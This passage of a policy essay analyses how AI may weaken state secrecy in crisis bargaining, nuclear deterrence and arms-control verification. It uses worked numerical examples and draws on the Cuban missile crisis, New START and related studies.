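Losing the first week of secrecy might have done the most harm. Good Authority notes that controlling the images helped Washington keep the early days of the crisis secret, even during an election campaign. If the public had learned of the missiles on 16 October, when Kennedy still expected to destroy them, he might have felt he had to attack before he had considered a blockade.

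News of the meeting with Dobrynin would have mattered much less, since people expect governments to talk in a crisis. A Turkish protest would have been awkward, but Kennedy could have answered it privately. People would have learned little from the removal of the missiles, because Washington announced it in early 1963 and presented it as modernisation.

A leak on the night of 27 October is the hardest to judge. It might have wrecked the bargain or pushed Kennedy to accept the trade openly through the United Nations. An open trade would have hurt him politically and strained NATO, but it would have ended the crisis.

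### Bargaining when a rival knows the minimum

Besides exposing a bargain, AI might help a government infer from open data the least its opponent would accept. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) expect AI to change bargaining in which states use or threaten force. Their paper, *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from a study group at Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a hypothetical future system that could predict very precisely how likely a battle is and how it would end. The paper doesn't discuss minimum terms, but in Fearon's model the least a state will accept depends on how well it expects to do in a war.

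If both sides believed the same prediction, they would have one less reason to fight, since they would no longer disagree about who would win. In Fearon's $100 example with even odds, each would know that the other would take $31 rather than go to war. But they would still have to agree on a split between $31 and $69, and each would want to show that it could not accept as little as $31.

One way to do this is to make a public vow, a tactic Schelling described. Suppose Blue's leader vows on television to accept no less than $55, and breaking the vow would bring a political loss worth $25. Accepting $54 is then worth only $29, less than the $30 Blue expects from war. Red knows this and offers $55. But if Red's leader has made the same vow, they need $110 and have only $100 to divide, so they fight.

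If AI makes it easy to infer the least a government would accept, that government has more reason to make such a vow, because it can no longer protect itself by keeping its minimum secret. AI could therefore push bargaining into public, where leaders find it hardest to back down. A government could also respond by leaving its minimum undecided until the last moment. Nobody appears to have tested the effect on real negotiations.

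Mishra and colleagues also worry that some autonomous weapons leave little room for diplomacy, because they are meant to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from minutes to seconds. In 1962 Robert Kennedy's offer and Khrushchev's answer took a night, which would be far too slow if machines could spread the fighting within minutes.

One suggestion is that autonomous weapons could make threats more credible without a large mobilisation. That would help if it let a state show resolve less provocatively. But in Fearon's account, mobilisation is convincing partly because it is costly, so a less costly substitute may be less convincing.

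### Whether fakes can restore deniability

AI that helps expose secrets also makes it easier to forge them. A leader can call a leaked recording a fake, and people may be unsure whom to believe. If 20 recordings of secret concessions are circulating and only one is genuine, someone who can't tell them apart has reason to doubt them all.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested a version of this on more than 15,000 Americans for *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support from people who had only read about it, but generally not from people who had seen a video. Fake videos have become much more convincing since those experiments, so this difference may be shrinking.

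Such doubt could suit secret diplomacy. The rival knows what happened because it took part in the talks, while the public can't be sure, much as in Korea. Allies are harder to keep in doubt because their intelligence agencies can check. A promise is also easier to deny than a physical change, since several companies could photograph an empty launch site, but Robert Kennedy's words to Dobrynin left nothing for a satellite to photograph.

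Forgeries can also ruin real talks. A fake transcript of a leader offering a concession may force that leader to promise publicly never to make it. If a forged account of a deal to trade American missiles in Turkey for Soviet missiles in Cuba had spread on 26 October 1962, Kennedy might have denied it so firmly that he could not have offered the real deal the next day.

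## Choosing a response when a secret cannot be kept

A government that expects a rival to uncover one of its secrets can prepare a denial. It can also protect the secret for longer, shorten the time it needs the secret, make exposure harmless, or disclose the secret on its own terms.

| Course | When it suits | What it costs | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the secret longer | The owner knows how rivals search and can block them cheaply | Slower work, less practice and fewer people who can spot mistakes | A test team finds the secret faster each year |
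| Need it for less time | The fact can change often, like a position, or the owner can settle it late, like a date | Tired crews, worn equipment and rushed decisions | The rival can act faster than the owner can change the fact |
| Make its loss harmless | Something besides secrecy can protect what matters | Usually the most money and years of preparation | The rival can add threats more cheaply than the owner can add protection |
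| Disclose it | Exposure is likely soon, and the audience would react better to hearing it from the owner | The owner can never take it back | The audience doesn't believe it, or the rival quickly counters it |

A rival that has uncovered a secret will usually hide that fact, so if the secret's owner waits for proof, it may wait too long. The test team in the table gives earlier warning by searching for the secret with the tools a rival would have.

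### The position of a missile truck

A missile truck that moves every six hours is in danger once an opponent can find and strike it within four. Decoys that delay the opponent by another three hours make it safe again, because finding and striking it would then take seven hours.

The crew could instead move every three hours. If each move takes an hour, the truck would spend eight hours a day rather than four on open roads, where radar satellites can see it.

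Suppose the opponent learns to recognise the decoys, and the four hours it needs today halve every two years. In four years it will need only one hour, which is as long as the truck takes to change sites. Concrete shelters could help the missiles survive even if the opponent knew where they were. But if shelters take five years to build, an army that starts today will finish a year late. It has to start building while moving the missiles and using decoys still work.

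The army can disclose how many trucks it has, but it should keep their locations secret. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the western United States. The shelters would have had roof openings so that Soviet satellites could count the missiles before they were moved and hidden again. An attacker would have needed at least 4,600 warheads to be sure of hitting all 200. President Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981, after strong opposition in Nevada and Utah.

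### A fallback position in talks

In Fearon's example of bargaining over $100, a rival that might have offered a government $50 offers only $31 once it knows the government's minimum. Keeping that minimum secret is therefore worth $19 to the government.

The government can protect the figure by telling only a few ministers and keeping it off computers. If the risk of exposure is still 2% a week, it reaches 41% over six months of talks. If ministers settle the figure only two weeks before the end, the risk is 4%, but negotiators won't know until then which trades they can make, and ministers may decide badly in a hurry.

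The government can reduce the harm from losing the secret by improving what it would get if the talks failed. A new ally or better defences might raise that value from $30 to $45. A rival that learned the new minimum would still have to offer $46, so the secret would be worth only $4.

Announcing the minimum would give the rival the $19 at once. Telling a mediator in confidence is safer, because if both sides do so, the mediator can say whether a deal is possible without revealing either figure. Cryptographic methods also let two computers make the same comparison without a mediator. But each side has a reason to exaggerate its minimum, and if both do, the comparison may wrongly show that no deal is possible. The government would usually do better to delay settling its minimum and use the time to improve its alternatives.

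### Surviving without hiding

In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller (2021) expected the nuclear powers to lose the ability to hide their retaliatory forces within 20 to 25 years. She expected this to happen to all of them at about the same time because they are competing for the same sensors. Sanchez's work on submarines suggests that date is too early for the open ocean. But navies build submarines to last for decades, so planners can't ignore the forecast.

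Equal exposure seems unlikely to be stable, though Gottemoeller considers whether it might be. Exposed weapons give both sides a reason to strike first, and Gottemoeller expects that all of them would have to stand on high alert.

Mobility can help even when the opponent is watching, because a truck can drive clear of the blast before a missile arrives, unless the missile can correct its course in flight. Hardening can force an attacker to use two warheads instead of one, though accurate missiles reduce this benefit.

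Building more launchers is the simplest response, but it can make the problem worse. Suppose Red and Blue have equal forces, each wants 100 missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of the other side's. Each side then needs 200 missiles. If better tracking raises the chance to 90%, only 20 of the 200 would survive, and each side would need 1,000 missiles to be left with 100. Every missile that Blue adds for retaliation could also attack Red, so Red has to add more too. If each missile carried two warheads, each side would need 10,000 missiles.

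New launchers provoke less of an arms race if they are poor at destroying the other side's missiles or expensive to hunt. *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic* (Regehr, 2018) reports that military planners assumed the United States would need five attack submarines to track one missile submarine. Adding a missile submarine is therefore a fairly cheap way to stay ahead of the hunters. Regehr still expects states that fear for their submarines to build more of them and start an arms race. Putting more warheads on fewer submarines would be worse, because each submarine would be a more tempting target.

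No treaty has limited such a race between the two largest nuclear powers since New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*).

Surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the "always/never" rule for American nuclear command, which requires that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order. If three communication links each have an 80% chance of surviving an attack and fail independently, at least one will survive about 99% of the time. Replacing analogue equipment with digital systems can make the links faster and more resilient, but if all three use the same software, one flaw could disable them together. Leaders who trust their links to survive have less reason to launch on warning.

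### Changing encryption without knowing the date

A ministry has to decide how fast to replace its encryption without knowing when a rival will break it. Suppose it can finish in four years for $100 million or in one year for $300 million. If it takes four years and a rival breaks the old encryption during the last three, it loses secrets worth $2 billion. The faster replacement is worth the extra $200 million if the chance of such a break is above 10%. If rushing also creates a 2% chance of exposing the same secrets, that adds an average of $40 million to the cost and raises the threshold to 12%.

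After the Anthropic and OpenAI discoveries, 12% looks like a low threshold for a ministry that doesn't know whether its own method is affected. If the ministry hurries needlessly, it wastes money, but if it waits too long, it can't get back the messages its rival has copied. It should start with the messages that must stay secret longest, since under Mosca's inequality they are the most exposed.

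### Agreements to limit the search

Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, suggests that nuclear states could agree not to target each other's retaliatory forces. Such a promise is almost impossible to check, because a crew may be able to load new targets in minutes.

A ban on software for finding missile trucks would be just as hard to enforce. The same program might count lorries for a transport company, and anyone could hide a copy on a memory stick. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the overlap between civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Inspections have to be more intrusive when the uses are harder to tell apart.

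States could instead limit satellites, underwater drones and seabed sensors, since these are physical objects that others can sometimes see and count. But software can extract more information from the same sensors every year, so a limit on sensors would become less effective even if every state obeyed it.

States could also monitor the training of AI models. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. Large runs are fairly visible because they need data centres and a lot of power. Daley accepts that computing power is an imperfect measure, partly because more efficient methods can produce the same abilities with less of it. A computing threshold would be an especially poor way to limit tracking, because a program that only recognises trucks probably needs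 far less computing than the largest general-purpose models.

Submarine sanctuaries limit where ships and aircraft go, so compliance can be checked without inspecting software. In 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed areas in northern waters where navies would not hunt submarines. Regehr argues that if Russia believed its missile submarines were safe in the Arctic, it would have less reason to send them on patrol near American and European coasts, where they could launch missiles with less warning.

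To check that a sanctuary is empty of hunters, however, its owner must be able to detect very quiet submarines. Even with only a 20% chance of detecting each intrusion, it would have an 89% chance of detecting at least one of ten intrusions. The opponent also learns from a sanctuary where to look. In the earlier example, 100 vessels needed ten days to cover 10 million square kilometres, but they could cover a sanctuary a tenth that size in a day if the agreement collapsed.

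Current policy is moving away from reassuring Russia about the safety of its missile submarines. In May 2026, nine nations practised hunting submarines in the Norwegian Sea, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. FDD considers tracking Russian submarines critical to protecting allied forces and seabed equipment. NATO would have to give up some of that conventional protection to reassure Russia.

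Notification is more promising. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia tell each other before they launch long-range ballistic missiles. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, found that these notifications were continuing even though those under New START had stopped. Each side can check the other's launch notifications with its own radars and warning satellites, whatever software the other uses.

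Crisis hotlines are useful if each side can be sure who is speaking. Because AI can imitate a leader's voice, a modern hotline needs a reliable way to prove the sender's identity, though even then it cannot show that the sender is telling the truth.

### Why an inspection can expose a state to attack

Many agreements need inspectors, who may see more than they need to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to reveal enough for one side to trust that the other is complying, but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to use what it learns in a war or an arms race, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

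Suppose a state would gain 40 by cheating successfully and lose 60 if caught. Cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is at least 40%. Satellites alone provide a 10% chance, so inspections must add 30 percentage points. Suppose also that every ten points added by inspections give the inspecting state military information worth 4, and that it gains 15 from keeping the agreement. Thirty points would give it information worth 12, which is less than 15, so it would keep the agreement. If every ten points gave it information worth 6, the total would be 18, and it would do better to break the agreement and use the information.

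Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because building one was hard to hide. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed these inspections, partly because they would have revealed what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even after suspending its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between openness and safety, the 2003 war would have been avoided. That seems too confident, since Washington had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone, but the conflict does explain why a state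 might obstruct inspectors even after it has stopped its weapons programmes.

The 1987 treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles shows a way around the problem. The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised it couldn't safely accept them itself. American negotiators later designed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

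### Whether AI makes monitoring easier

AI can raise the chance of detecting a violation from outside, but it can also help inspectors learn more from each visit. In the example above, suppose AI raises outside detection from 10% to 20%, so that inspections need to add only 20 points, but also doubles the value of what inspectors learn, from 4 to 8 for every ten points. The information is then worth 16, and the agreement that used to hold fails. If AI instead raises outside detection to 30%, inspections need to add only ten points, the information is worth 8, and the agreement holds.

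Jane Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains why AI could have a large effect on inspections. A state used to know fairly well what to hide from inspectors. Now an opponent might use AI to combine harmless details into dangerous information, so the state can no longer tell which details are safe to show. The opponent could try to reassure the state by revealing how the software works, but this could expose software that may have other military uses. Daley adds that an opponent can store inspection data and analyse it later with better systems. A state may therefore refuse an inspection that would be safe with today's AI.

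Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, examine a related race between states that want to build nuclear weapons secretly and states trying to catch them. They score each side's technology on an index. Detection starts at 50 and improves in occasional steps, often after a crisis, while concealment starts at 20 and grows with commercial AI and manufacturing. In their slowest scenario, concealment overtakes detection after about six years, and the chance of at least one undetected attempt to build a bomb within ten years is 16%. In their fastest scenario, where AI capabilities double every seven months, the chance is 33%, rising to 76% if states become more willing to try as detection gets worse.

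A crash programme to improve detection nearly eliminates the risk in the slow scenario but barely reduces the 33% risk in the fast one. This result depends heavily on Allison and Herzog's assumptions. They let concealment rise as high as 120, while even the crash programme raises detection only to 82. Their formula also makes the detection rate drop from 98% when detection is ten points ahead of concealment to 12% when it is ten points behind. They say the index is not meant to predict. It is better evidence for investing in detection early than for any particular percentage.

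Their study concerns secret weapons programmes, not the positions of existing missiles. Catching a secret bomb programme early can prevent a state from acquiring nuclear weapons, but the same satellites and software may help an attacker find the missiles that deter it. A state with hidden missiles may therefore object to better monitoring even if it does not intend to cheat.

Morić and Korda propose replacing New START with an arrangement that needs no on-site inspectors. States would open silo doors when satellites passed over, and AI would help count bombers in radar images. There is some precedent for this, since until 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union observed the limits of SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the US Senate never approved, without on-site inspections.

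A state could also do some of this without waiting for an agreement. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, calls this "demonstrative verification". The state proves its restraint through openness and chooses what to show.

Catching a violation achieves little if nobody responds, and better AI would not overcome a government's reluctance to act. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to preserve the agreement. The Aerospace Corporation (2024), an American research organisation, found in its study of space arms control that governments had often blamed verification for mainly political failures, which better AI would not prevent either.

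Missile trucks are the hardest to monitor by satellite. Morić and Korda suggest painting satellite-readable codes on them to make them easier to count. The same codes could help an opponent use software to follow each truck from site to site and learn its crew's habits. It would be safer for crews to display the codes only in their garrisons on agreed days, then cover them before driving away.
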